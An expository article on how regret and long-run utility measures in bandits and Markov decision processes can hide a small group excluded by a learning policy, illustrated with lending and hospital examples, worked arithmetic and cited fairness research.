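# How regret and long-run utility can miss a small group harmed by a learning policy, and which criteria would show the harm

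## Learning policies, regret, long-run utility and excluded groups

A learning policy is a rule that chooses an action for each person who arrives and updates itself from the outcomes it observes. Lenders can use one to approve loans, employers to pick candidates for interview, and websites to choose which article a visitor sees. Researchers usually judge such a policy by a single number that adds up over everyone it has dealt with. This may be cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost compared with some better policy, or long-run utility, which is the average or discounted reward the policy earns over time. Because these numbers are sums, a policy might keep refusing every member of a small group and still score well, depending on what the sum includes.

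### The loop of decision, outcome and update

A lender makes a good illustration. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, divide the lender's work into periods, each with the same steps:

- Fit. The lender trains a model on all past loans with known outcomes. The model turns an applicant's features (income, credit history and so on) into an estimated probability of repayment.
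- Predict. The model scores this period's applicants, including people who were unsuccessful before and have come back. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, say 50%.
- Collect. The lender waits to see who repays and adds those cases to the training data. Refused applicants add nothing, because a loan that nobody made has no repayment record.

Then the next period begins by fitting the model again. Most of the problems come from the last step, because the model's own decisions determine which data it will be trained on.

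### Bandits, contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

Theorists study this loop in three standard models. In a multi-armed bandit, the policy picks one of a fixed set of actions in each round and observes the reward of that action only. It receives no information about the person affected, so the best it can do is find the single action with the highest average reward.

In a contextual bandit, the policy receives a context, meaning the features of the person who has arrived, then chooses an action and receives its reward. Lending fits this model fairly well, with "approve" and "refuse" as the actions.

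In a Markov decision process, actions can also change the situations the learner faces later. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving to each next state that depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning is the study of learning in Markov decision processes. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain that a contextual bandit takes the sequence of contexts as given, while a reinforcement learner also tries to influence it.

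The difference between a contextual bandit and a Markov decision process matters in lending. A person without a credit history gets a low score and is refused a loan, and the refusal prevents the person from building a history. Chien and colleagues put the number of American consumers in this position at about 26 million. A Markov decision process can represent the refusal's effect on credit history if the state includes the applicant's credit file, but a contextual bandit cannot.

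### Cumulative regret and long-run utility

Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ for a person with features $x$. The lender does not know this function. Foster and Rakhlin define cumulative regret over $T$ rounds of a contextual bandit as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f^*\big(x_t,\pi^*(x_t)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the person who arrives in round $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the learning policy takes, and $\pi^*(x)$ is the best action for someone with features $x$. The policy $\pi^*$ serves here as the comparator, the policy (or the best member of a class of policies) that sets the standard. Other comparators are possible. In the plain multi-armed bandit it is the best single action for everybody, which is a much easier standard to meet, so a regret figure means little until one knows its comparator.

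If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit, a default costs 1 unit and a refusal brings 0, then lending to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying earns $0.7-0.3=0.4$ on average. Refusing that person therefore adds 0.4 to regret, while approving someone with a 40% chance of repaying adds 0.2. Regret adds both kinds of mistake into one total, which doesn't show who was affected by them. The reward here is also the lender's, so regret leaves out what the loan was worth to the applicant unless that is included in the reward.

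Long-run utility has no comparator and comes in two versions. The average reward, in the form that *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it, is

$$\rho=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. The discounted reward is

$$\eta=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

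so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 rounds away counts for about 37% of the same reward today. A lender who discounts heavily therefore has less reason to pay now for knowledge that will be useful later.

The policy with the least regret is also the policy with the most reward, because the comparator's total does not depend on what the learner does. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) makes this point for total reward in contextual bandits, and *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes it for discounted reward. Switching between regret and utility will therefore not, by itself, protect a small group.

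Long-run utility is easier to check than regret. A lender can calculate its average reward to date from its own records, but calculating regret requires $f^*$ for the people it turned away, which those records do not contain. Theorists prove bounds on regret under assumptions, and people who run simulations can compute it because they specified $f^*$ themselves.

Researchers have good reasons for using these measures. One is that they reward fast learning, because they count every round, so losses during years of experiments worsen a policy's score. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor choosing treatments, where regret covers the quality of care for every patient treated along the way as well as the quality of the treatment the doctor ends up with.

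The other reason is that regret allows guarantees. The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to zero and the policy's average reward catches up with the comparator's. In a multi-armed bandit with $A$ actions, the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which always takes the action with the highest reward still plausible on the data so far, has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithmic factors. With two actions and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 units in total, or 0.0014 units per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee allows some mistakes but is still quite strong, and it applies to the total regret over all rounds.

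In Markov decision processes, such guarantees need a further assumption. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* requires the best achievable average reward to be the same from every starting state. Otherwise the learner could unknowingly enter a state from which it can never do as well again, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. In effect, early mistakes must be reversible, which is not obviously true when refusals have locked a person out of credit.

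### Exploration and selective labels

In all three models, the policy observes only the outcome of the action it takes. Foster and Rakhlin show how much damage this can do in an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy policy tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far.

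With probability 1/4, the single trial of action 2 gives a reward of 0. The policy's estimates are then 0 for action 2 and 1/2 for action 1, so it never chooses action 2 again and never gets an observation that could correct the estimate. It loses 1/4 per round on average for as long as it runs. The error persists because feedback is partial. If the policy observed both rewards in every round, the greedy rule would soon correct this error.

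The standard fix is exploration, which means choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to learn its outcome. The simplest version, ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With a well-chosen ε, its regret is of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors. In the example with two actions and a million rounds, this is about 12,600 units, much worse than 1,400. The regret is higher because ε-greedy keeps trying actions that it could already have ruled out.

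A lender can explore only by approving some applicants whom the model would refuse. Refusing a few promising applicants at random would teach the lender nothing, because outcomes are observed only for people who receive a favourable decision. This problem is called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it with bail hearings, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

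Real lending records can lack repayment outcomes for most applicants. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American lending platform. Only 53,367 of them led to loans with known repayment outcomes. Another 180,903, or 46% of the total, had recorded credit scores below the platform's minimum of 660, and none of these led to a loan. Although that minimum was a fixed rule, a learning policy that refuses a group in every round also leaves no repayment outcomes for that group. Outcomes for accepted applicants are a poor guide to how the refused applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses records from a German bank in which 169 of 4,000 accepted borrowers, about 4%, defaulted. The bank had refused 5,780 other applicants because it thought they were more likely to default.

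Collecting more data of the same kind does not reveal the hidden outcomes. Mansouri gives a small example in which the records would be identical whether the hidden outcomes were all good or all bad, however many records there were. A hospital that loses track of a patient may find the missing result in another hospital's files, but if nobody made a loan, there is no repayment record to find.

### Systematic exclusion, justified and unjustified

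Systematic exclusion means refusing everyone with certain features in every round, even as the model is updated. Chien and colleagues call it censoring, a term from survival analysis, where it refers to outcomes that go unobserved. By their definition, a system censors the features $x$ from some period onwards if every later model predicts a bad outcome for $x$. The system then never observes an actual outcome for $x$ without outside intervention.

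The definition applies to features, not individuals, so if the system excludes one applicant in this way, it excludes everyone with the same recorded features. A combination of features can also define the group, as in Chien and colleagues' example of applicants who are under 35 and have no credit card. Possibly nobody has thought of these applicants as a group before, let alone checked how the system treats them.

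Excluding a group can be justified, depending on whether its members would have repaid. Real groups contain some people who would repay and some who would default, so a lender who cannot tell them apart is justified in excluding the group when its repayment rate would be below the break-even rate, which is 50% with the payoffs used above. But an excluded group leaves no repayment records, so the lender's records cannot show whether the exclusion was justified.

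One of Chien and colleagues' worked examples shows how unjustified exclusion can begin. In a group of 100 past borrowers, 70 repaid, but the records wrongly list 40% of those repayments as defaults, so only 42 appear in the data. A model that fits these data perfectly estimates a repayment rate of 42%. This is below the 50% threshold, so the lender refuses the entire group. Without new loans to the group, the lender gets no better records to correct the estimate, although the true rate is still 70%.

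Bad records are only one way this exclusion can begin. The original training data may lack the group's good borrowers, or the lender may tighten its threshold once, during a downturn, and get no more repayment data on the group. A feature that used to be compulsory on the application form may become optional. In each case the policy fails as the greedy policy did in the two-action example, but only for applicants with one set of features. This affects the score, because the policy loses something only in rounds when a member of the group arrives.

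### The claim about population measures

Exploration is the obvious remedy, and theorists have proved that exploring policies achieve low regret. Chien and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They write that exploring policies are guaranteed only to optimise "population measures of long-term utility or regret", and that these measures may not show censoring because they are "too broad to capture the impact of a small group of ...". A population measure, such as regret, average reward or discounted reward, adds or averages over everyone the policy decides about.

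By definition, the standard guarantees concern a total. Whether that total hardly changes when a policy shuts out a small group depends on the size of the group, how much each refusal lowers the total, how long the policy runs and which comparator is used. Chien and colleagues are therefore right to say "may".

They also make the claim in passing, in their discussion of related work, without a proof or an experiment. For their simulations, they report predictive accuracy, the numbers of good and bad borrowers approved, approval rates and several other quantities, but not regret. In nearly all the simulations, the excluded group makes up 15% of applicants, which is not especially small. Two paragraphs later, they cite *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2020), by Kilbertus and others, for the result that deterministic approval rules have suboptimal regret because such rules explore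 too little, and they describe this as a possible consequence of censoring. So by their own account, regret sometimes does reflect exclusion. The claim is best read as a plausible conjecture that still needs to be worked out.

It also concerns only one of two harms that are easily confused. A policy can refuse a group's members without ever testing them, which is systematic exclusion and comes from too little exploration, or it can experiment on them more than on others. Raghavan and colleagues address the second concern, that exploration may give the current user a worse choice for the benefit of later users and that some groups may bear too much of this burden. In lending, for example, a person who accepts an exploratory loan and defaults is left with a damaged credit record.

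Correcting the first harm, turning away people in the group who would have repaid, can easily cause the second, lending to people in the group who could not repay. To find out whether an excluded group repays, a lender has to lend to some of its members while the model still predicts that they will default. Both harms increase regret, so regret does not distinguish between them, even when it is added up for the group alone.

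## Checking whether a regret or average-utility figure could hide an excluded group

A small example shows that Chien and colleagues' claim can be true. A lender receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from members of a group S. Every applicant, in S or not, repays with probability 0.7. An approval is worth 0.5 if the applicant repays and −0.5 if not, or 0.2 on average, and a refusal is worth 0. For simplicity, suppose a loan is worth as much to the applicant as to the lender.

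The best policy approves everyone and earns 2,000 units. Policy A refuses everyone in S and approves everyone else. Policy B refuses a random 1.5% of all applicants, so each applicant loses 0.003 on average.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | 20 | 30 |
| Mean utility, all applicants | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Mean utility, members of S | 0 | 0.197 |
| Mean utility, everyone else | 0.2 | 0.197 |

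Policy A scores better than Policy B on both population measures, although A turns away all 100 members of S and B turns away only one or two. A later section applies some other criteria that rank B first.

Whether a real figure could hide a group like S depends on the group's share of applicants, how long the policy has run, whether the group grows as fast as the rest of the population, what the comparator is, and whether refused people keep applying.

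### The group's share of applicants

A population average weights each group by its size. If S makes up a share $p$ of applicants and each member loses $\Delta$, the average falls by $p\Delta$, which here is $0.01\times 0.2=0.002$. Policy A therefore has lower regret than Policy B as long as S is below 1.5% of applicants. If S were 15% of applicants, the size of the excluded group in most of Chien and colleagues' simulations, A's regret would be 300, ten times B's.

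*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern representation disparity. The average loss is low even though one group's loss is high, because the group is too small to raise the average much. The paper's main example is speech recognition that works well overall but badly for minority accents. A regret or average-utility figure can hide harm to a small group by the same arithmetic.

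The arithmetic also works backwards, which gives a simple test. Divide the average regret per applicant by the cost of one wrongful refusal, and the result is the largest share of applicants that the policy could be wrongly refusing in every case. For Policy B this is $0.003/0.2$, or 1.5%. B doesn't exclude any group, but its regret figure cannot show that, because a policy that refused one group of 150 people would have the same figure. (The test assumes that no decision ever beats the comparator's.)

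The harm is harder to detect for a lender who looks only at realised profit. The value of a single loan has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the total for 10,000 applicants varies by about 46 units by chance, more than twice the loss from refusing S. The gap of 0.002 would reach two standard errors only with about 210,000 applicants, and the lender would still need to know that 0.2 was achievable.

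People without a credit record are a real group of roughly this size. Chien and colleagues' figure of 26 million comes from a 2015 report by the American consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, which has since said the estimate should be roughly halved. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* puts the current number at 7 million, or 2.7% of the population. If these people applied in proportion to their numbers, repaid like everyone else in the example and never got a loan, mean utility would be 0.1946 instead of 0.2. That is lower than Policy B's figure, but it would hardly alarm someone who couldn't compare the two.

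The other factor, $\Delta$, can be zero. Suppose the lender has money for only 9,900 loans and must refuse 100 people. Since all the applicants are equally good, it can refuse exactly the members of S in every period without adding to its regret. A policy can therefore have small regret while repeatedly disadvantaging the same people. Zhang and Wang (2026) raise this problem in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* for platforms that choose which creators or sellers to show.

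### How long the policy has run

Excluding S adds 0.002 to regret in every round, while the regret from learning grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In a linear contextual bandit, where expected reward is a linear function of the person's features, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, according to *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026). Ignoring constants, the regret from exclusion overtakes the regret from learning at $T=250{,}000$, when both are 500 and the policy has refused 2,500 members of S.

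Before that point, most of the regret shown on a chart comes from learning. After 10,000 rounds, for instance, learning accounts for 100 units of regret and exclusion for 20.

In general, the two losses are equal at $T=1/(p\Delta)^2$, after $1/(p\Delta^2)$ refusals. For a group one tenth the size of S, this would take a hundred times as many rounds, 25 million, and ten times as many members would be refused by then.

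These numbers depend heavily on the learning rate. Zhang and Wang study linear problems in which few people fall close to the borderline between two actions, and there regret without a fairness requirement grows only as $\log T$. The loss from exclusion would then exceed that regret after about 4,200 rounds and 42 refusals. This estimate is probably too optimistic because the constants can be large, but it shows that one should find out which guarantee applies before deciding how many rounds are enough.

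Long-run utility can give little weight to a small group when future rounds are discounted. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to assuming that the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each round. With $\gamma=0.99$, the lender acts as if it had a 1% chance of closing after every application and were about equally likely to close before or after the first member of S arrives. Approving S instead of refusing it adds only $0.002/(1-0.99)=0.2$ to total discounted utility, the value of one average loan. If finding out whether S repays costs more than that, a lender maximizing discounted utility has no reason to do it.

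Average reward has the opposite fault. It is a limit over infinitely many rounds, so anything that lasts for a finite time has no effect on it. Dewanto and Gallagher call the criterion "underselective" because it ignores rewards in transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. A policy that refuses S for a million rounds, turning away 10,000 people, and then approves S forever has an average reward of 0.2, the same as a policy that approves S from the beginning.

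### Groups that grow more slowly than the population

So far S has been a fixed 1% of applicants. Suppose instead that it has 1,000 arrivals in the first million rounds and that its arrivals grow as $\sqrt{T}$, perhaps because the lender keeps expanding into places where few such people live. A policy that always refuses them has regret of $0.2\sqrt{T}$, which is 200 after a million rounds and 2,000 after 100 million. By then the policy has turned away 10,000 people, but its average regret per round has fallen from 0.0002 to 0.00002 and continues towards zero.

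This is worse than the horizon problem because waiting doesn't help. No member of S ever gets a loan, even though the policy's regret is of the usual sublinear order $\sqrt{T}$ and its average reward is 0.2, the best possible.

Some group-specific definitions have the same gap. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) defines group regret as the regret from rounds in which a member of the group arrives. Under its definition, a policy has no group regret if this quantity, divided by the group's expected number of arrivals, goes to zero for every group with a fixed positive share. The definition does not cover a group whose share shrinks towards zero. Per-member regret, which is group regret divided by the number of members who have actually arrived, would stay at 0.2 for S however rare its members became.

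Groups defined by combinations of features raise a similar problem. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million combinations, so a million applicants average about one applicant per combination. Many such groups are too small at any given time to affect the total, even if their shares of the applicants are fixed.

### What the comparator does with the group

All the regret figures so far come from a comparator that approves S. Many comparators would not.

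Suppose that 400 of the applicants outside S repay with probability 0.3, so a loan to one of them loses 0.2 on average. Suppose also that every rule in the comparator class approves people above some cutoff on a single credit score, and that these 400 have the same low score as the members of S. Approving all 500 would bring $100\times 0.2-400\times 0.2=-60$, so the best rule in the class refuses them all, including S. A policy that does the same has zero regret for as long as it runs. If rent payments could distinguish the two groups, a comparator that also used them would reveal a loss of 0.2 for each member of S.

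With an even weaker comparator, regret can be negative. The best single action for everybody, which here is still "approve", earns 1,840 units. The policy that refuses all 500 earns 1,900, so its regret against this comparator is −60, because the gain from correctly refusing the 400 outweighs the loss on S.

Ling and Ziani prove a general version of this for recommender systems. In a simple case of their construction, two thirds of visitors value only one item, the remaining third value only another, and each item is worth 1 to the people who like it. A policy without access to a visitor's group can do no better than show everyone the majority's item, which earns 2/3 per round. Its regret is zero compared with the best fixed item, but compared with a policy that has access to the group, it is 1/3 per round and so grows linearly. A third of visitors get nothing of value whichever comparator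 is used, so a badly chosen comparator can hide the neglect of a large group.

### External regret and policy regret

Even a comparator that approves S can mislead if refusals change the people refused. External regret compares the learning policy with the best fixed alternative on the rewards that arose under the learning policy's own decisions. Policy regret instead uses the rewards the alternative would have earned had it made every decision from the start. The two agree when past decisions don't affect later rewards. Otherwise, external regret has no natural interpretation, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

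Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example in which external regret and policy regret differ greatly. One particular first action causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does next, and any other first action causes no loss. A learner that starts with the bad action has zero external regret, because in each round every action would have done equally badly. Its policy regret grows linearly, because a different first action would have avoided all the losses.

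Something similar could happen to S. Suppose its first ten members would use their loans to start businesses that employ later members, and without those businesses the later members repay only half the time. If the lender refuses the first ten, a loan to any of the other 90 is worth nothing on average, so refusing them adds nothing to external regret. External regret is then 2, while policy regret is 20. Test loans wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the later applicants would be poor risks by then.

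In *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021) study this problem using a bandit whose actions are whole communities. The return from a community depends on how often the decision-maker has invested in it. Returns rise at first, by smaller and smaller steps, and may later fall. In their leading example, one of two communities starts with a lower return but would overtake the other after enough investment. Algorithms designed for low external regret invest too much in the community that starts ahead and neglect the one that needs early investment.

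Lindner and colleagues' algorithm first invests in every community a few times. It then projects each community's latest rate of growth forward, up to a maximum return, and invests where the projected total is highest. If a community's growth falls short of the projection, the algorithm switches to another. They prove that its policy regret is sublinear when it observes returns without noise. Such a guarantee requires some assumption about how returns develop, because Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if past actions can affect rewards indefinitely. If the effects of an action end after a fixed number of rounds, sublinear policy regret can be guaranteed, and it is of order $T^{2/3}$ in a multi-armed bandit.

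Lindner and colleagues also simulated lending with 2003 American credit-score data on four ethnic groups. In each round, one person from each group applied for a loan, and the bank could approve only one. The reward was the change in the group's mean credit score, assuming that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's score and defaulting takes off 150. Their algorithm beat all six alternatives over long horizons. Over short ones, a simple greedy rule or a variant of Upper Confidence Bound could do better, so a short trial might well lead a bank to choose the wrong policy.

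Policy regret corrects the comparator but still measures only total reward. In Lindner and colleagues' model, always investing in the one community with the highest eventual return gives sublinear policy regret, whatever happens to the others. They defend the measure by arguing that resources should go to those who make the best use of them, but they accept that need and rights should come first in many settings. Policy regret therefore offers little protection to a small group with modest prospects.

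### People who stop applying

People who expect to be refused may not apply. Once everyone in S has stopped applying, Policy A approves all 9,900 remaining applicants. Its mean utility then rises from 0.198 to the maximum of 0.2, and its regret stops growing.

Partial departure has nearly the same effect. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) model a group's size in the next period as its present size times a retention rate, plus newcomers. For loans, they suggest that people stay if the lender approves them. If S has 10 newcomers per period and 90% of approved members return, approving everyone keeps the group at 100. If the lender refuses all of them and nobody returns, only the 10 newcomers apply each period, and mean utility is $9{,}900\times 0.2/9{,}910$, or about 0.1998. Nine tenths of the shortfall has disappeared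 from the average, although the people who left are no better off.

A formula for this error appears in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026), which deals with networks of learners that sometimes drop out. If person $i$ takes part with probability $p_i$ and receives utility $\mu_i$, then in a large population

$$\text{average among those who take part}-\text{average over everyone}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,\mu_i)}{\bar p},$$

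where $\bar p$ is the mean of the $p_i$. The average is too high whenever badly treated people are more likely to leave. In the example, the error is 0.0018, which accounts for the rise from 0.198 to 0.1998. With known participation probabilities one could remove the error, but a lender rarely knows them, because people who never apply leave no file.

Departures can also lead to more departures. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose share has begun to fall will keep losing share. A smaller group has less weight in the objective, so the decisions become less favourable to it, and more of its members leave. One sufficient condition is that people leave in response to the same loss that the decision-maker is minimising. This can happen even to a group that isn't small at first. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups with equal starting numbers and similar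 accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group with slightly fewer users, the retrained model then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

The Star's *Americans see growing risks of loan rejections* (2025) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which 8.5% of respondents needed credit but had not applied because they expected a refusal, the highest level since the survey began in 2013. The figure doesn't measure how many of them would have repaid, or whether they were right to expect a refusal, but it is far larger than the 1% in the example.

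Reporting totals per period and averages per applicant would help a little. After S leaves, the lender's expected total stays at 1,980 units instead of 2,000, even though its average looks perfect. Policy regret would also still include the loss if the comparator would have kept S applying.

### What sublinear regret rules out

Much of this has a good answer. Suppose that S keeps a fixed share $p$ of arrivals, and that the comparator is the policy that takes the best action for each person. This comparator approves S and gains $\Delta$ from each member. A learning policy that refuses all of S from round $t_0$ onwards then has regret of at least

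$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ge p\,\Delta\,(T-t_0).$$

Gains elsewhere cannot offset this loss, because no decision beats the comparator's on average. The regret is therefore linear, so a policy with sublinear regret cannot exclude S forever, however small $p$ is.

This result covers every group that has a fixed share and would benefit from approval, including groups that nobody has thought to define and that a check of selected groups would therefore miss. Chien and colleagues' remark is wrong if it means that regret can stay sublinear under these conditions while a group is permanently excluded without justification.

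But their definition of censoring refers to the lifetime of a deployed system, which is finite. Suppose a policy's regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$. Since each wrongful refusal costs 0.2, the policy can refuse at most $5\sqrt{T}$ members of S on average:

| Rounds | Members of S who have arrived | Refusals that the bound permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | all |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | all |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
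| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

Proved bounds usually have larger constants than this. When groups do not overlap, one of Ling and Ziani's algorithms runs a separate copy of Upper Confidence Bound for each group. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the regret of a group with an expected $m$ arrivals is $8\sqrt{m\ln(2T)}+4$. For S, this stays above $0.2m$, the regret from refusing every member, until about 24,700 members have arrived, which takes about 2.5 million rounds. Until then, the bound alone doesn't rule out total exclusion, although it describes the worst case and the algorithm would normally learn to approve S far sooner.

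The linear-regret argument therefore applies however small the group's share is, provided the share is fixed and above zero. It shows only that exclusion will end at some point, not how soon. It doesn't cover a group that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ or stops applying, because neither has a fixed share, and it fails if the comparator also refuses S. If early refusals make later members worse risks, the argument needs policy regret instead of external regret.

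It also applies only to policies that have such a guarantee. A lender that only refits its model to the loans it approved has no general guarantee, and good results on the first 100,000 applicants do not provide one.

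## Checking who bears the cost of exploration

A policy that explores enough to rule out permanent exclusion can still do nearly all of its exploring on one group. That group then bears almost all the losses from exploration, even though the policy's cumulative regret may be as low as any policy can achieve.

### A hospital with two groups of patients

In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) study this problem with a model they call the grouped bandit. In each round a member of one group arrives, and the policy chooses among the actions open to that group. An action has the same average reward for everyone who can receive it, so results from one group are useful for other groups that share the action.

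Suppose a hospital is trying out a new drug. Each patient can have either the new drug or an established one, and the established drug is different for groups A and B. The average reward is 0.3 for the new drug, 0.5 for A's established drug and 0.9 for B's, so giving a patient the new drug instead of the established one lowers the expected reward by 0.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The hospital knows the averages for the established drugs but not for the new one. Because each patient's result varies around the average with a variance of 1, the hospital has to give the new drug repeatedly to find out that it is worse.

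That number depends on how close the drugs are. Baek and Farias consider only policies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the average rewards happen to be. Suppose the new drug were really slightly better than 0.5. The probability that $n$ results would still look like those of a drug with an average of 0.3 is roughly $e^{-n(0.2)^2/2}$. Rejecting the drug by mistake would cost group A an amount proportional to $T$, so the policy has to get this probability down to about $1/T$, which takes

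$$n=\frac{2\log T}{0.2^2}=50\log T$$

tests. The statisticians Lai and Robbins proved the general lower bound in 1985. With a gap of $\Delta$ between the two drugs, the policy needs $2\log T/\Delta^2$ tests that cost $\Delta$ each, so the regret is $2\log T/\Delta$. If each group learned alone, A's regret would be $10\log T$ and B's would be $3.33\log T$. Group A pays more because a small difference takes more patients to detect.

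If the groups share their results, $50\log T$ tests are enough for both, and the hospital can run them on either group.

| | Group A's regret | Group B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | $10\log T$ | $3.33\log T$ | $13.33\log T$ |
| Shared results, all tests on A | $10\log T$ | 0 | $10\log T$ |
| Shared results, all tests on B | 0 | $30\log T$ | $30\log T$ |

Testing only on group A minimises total regret. Over a million patients, this requires about 690 tests and causes a loss of 138 units, all in group A. Sharing results lowers total regret by $3.33\log T$ compared with separate learning, and the entire reduction is in group B.

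The argument for this division is that a patient in A loses a third as much from a test as a patient in B does, and A is no worse off than it would be without B. But A's patients already have the worse treatment, and they get nothing for supplying the information that B's patients use. Baek and Farias think that whether this is objectionable depends on the application. They propose splitting the tests according to the Nash bargaining solution, which a later section examines.

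### Why every regret-optimal policy does this

Baek and Farias call a policy regret-optimal if, on every problem in the model, no other policy of the kind they consider has a lower long-run ratio of regret to $\log T$. Their Theorem 1 applies when one group's best action has a lower average reward than every other group's. Under any regret-optimal policy, that group has the same regret as if it had learned alone, apart from terms that grow more slowly than $\log T$.

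In outline, the proof goes as follows, with A again as the group whose best action is worst:

1. Take any action that is worse than A's best. Every other group has a best action that is better still, so this action is not the best one for anybody, and the policy uses it only to learn about it.
2. The policy must test the action often enough to rule it out for every group that can receive it. The group with the smallest gap needs the most tests, and this is A.
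3. Each test costs the patient's group its own gap, which is also smallest for A. The lowest possible total regret therefore comes from running exactly the number of tests that A needs and running them all on A.
4. An existing algorithm, KL-UCB, achieves this minimum. Any policy that gives another group more than a negligible share of the tests has higher regret, so it is not regret-optimal.
5. A ends up with all the tests it would have needed alone, at the same cost per test.

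The group that needs the most evidence is thus also the one where each test adds the least regret. By the same reasoning, if one group's best action is better than every other group's, that group incurs no regret of order $\log T$ from testing the actions it shares with others.

### The group's options matter, not its size

This proof does not depend on the sizes of the groups. A group with a fixed share $p$ of arrivals has about $pT$ members by round $T$, and $\log(pT)=\log T+\log p$, where the constant $\log p$ eventually becomes negligible. If 99% of the hospital's patients were in group A, they would still bear the whole burden of exploration, and the minority would benefit without sharing it. Someone who checks only whether minorities are overburdened could therefore miss an overburdened majority. A better first step is to compare the best option available to each group.

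A group's size does affect its regret per member. If A makes up half of a million patients, its regret per member is 138/500,000, or about 0.0003. If A makes up 1%, the same total regret of 138 is spread over 10,000 people, or about 0.014 each, and roughly 7% of them receive the inferior drug. A small group with poor options is therefore worst off, although the theorem itself concerns only the options.

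A group can also gain nothing from sharing without being treated unfairly. Suppose the new drug is better than A's established drug but worse than B's. Patients in A then take the new drug for their own benefit, and B learns about it without having to test it. Only patients in A can take part in any tests needed to show that A's established drug is inferior. A gains nothing from sharing, but no policy could have made its gain larger. Before objecting to how the tests were divided, one should check that another group could have taken some of them.

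How much the worst-off group can gain from shared results depends on how many actions the groups have in common. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse the case where every group acts in every round and the aim is to minimise the largest group regret. If the groups have no actions in common, sharing results doesn't help, and the largest regret is of order $\sqrt{kT}$ in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of actions open to the group with the most. If $N$ groups share all $k$ actions, they can spread the tests evenly and reduce this to order $\sqrt{kT/N}$, so nine groups could cut the largest regret to about a third.

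### How KL-UCB arrives at the same division

A hospital would not have to intend any of this. KL-UCB is a standard variant of the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, and nobody designed it to favour one group. For rewards like those in the example, it gives each drug an index of approximately

$$\text{average result so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the current round and $N$ is the number of patients who have had the drug. Each patient receives the available drug with the highest index. If we keep the assumption that the hospital knows the established drugs' averages, a patient in A gets the new drug when its index is above 0.5, and a patient in B gets it when the index is above 0.9.

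At first the index is high and both groups receive the new drug. Once the average has settled near 0.3, the index drops below 0.9 after about $5.6\log t$ tests, and patients in B stop receiving the drug. The index then rises slowly between tests because $\log t$ keeps growing. Whenever it passes 0.5, the next patient in A gets the new drug, and the index falls again.

The index can climb from 0.5 to 0.9 without another test only if $\log t$ becomes nine times as large. Starting from round 1,000, that would take until round $10^{27}$, and a patient from A will arrive long before then. Baek and Farias prove that the number of tests on B grows no faster than $\log\log T$.

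The algorithm never uses the group label, only the list of drugs each patient can take, so deleting the label from the data would leave the division unchanged and make it harder to notice.

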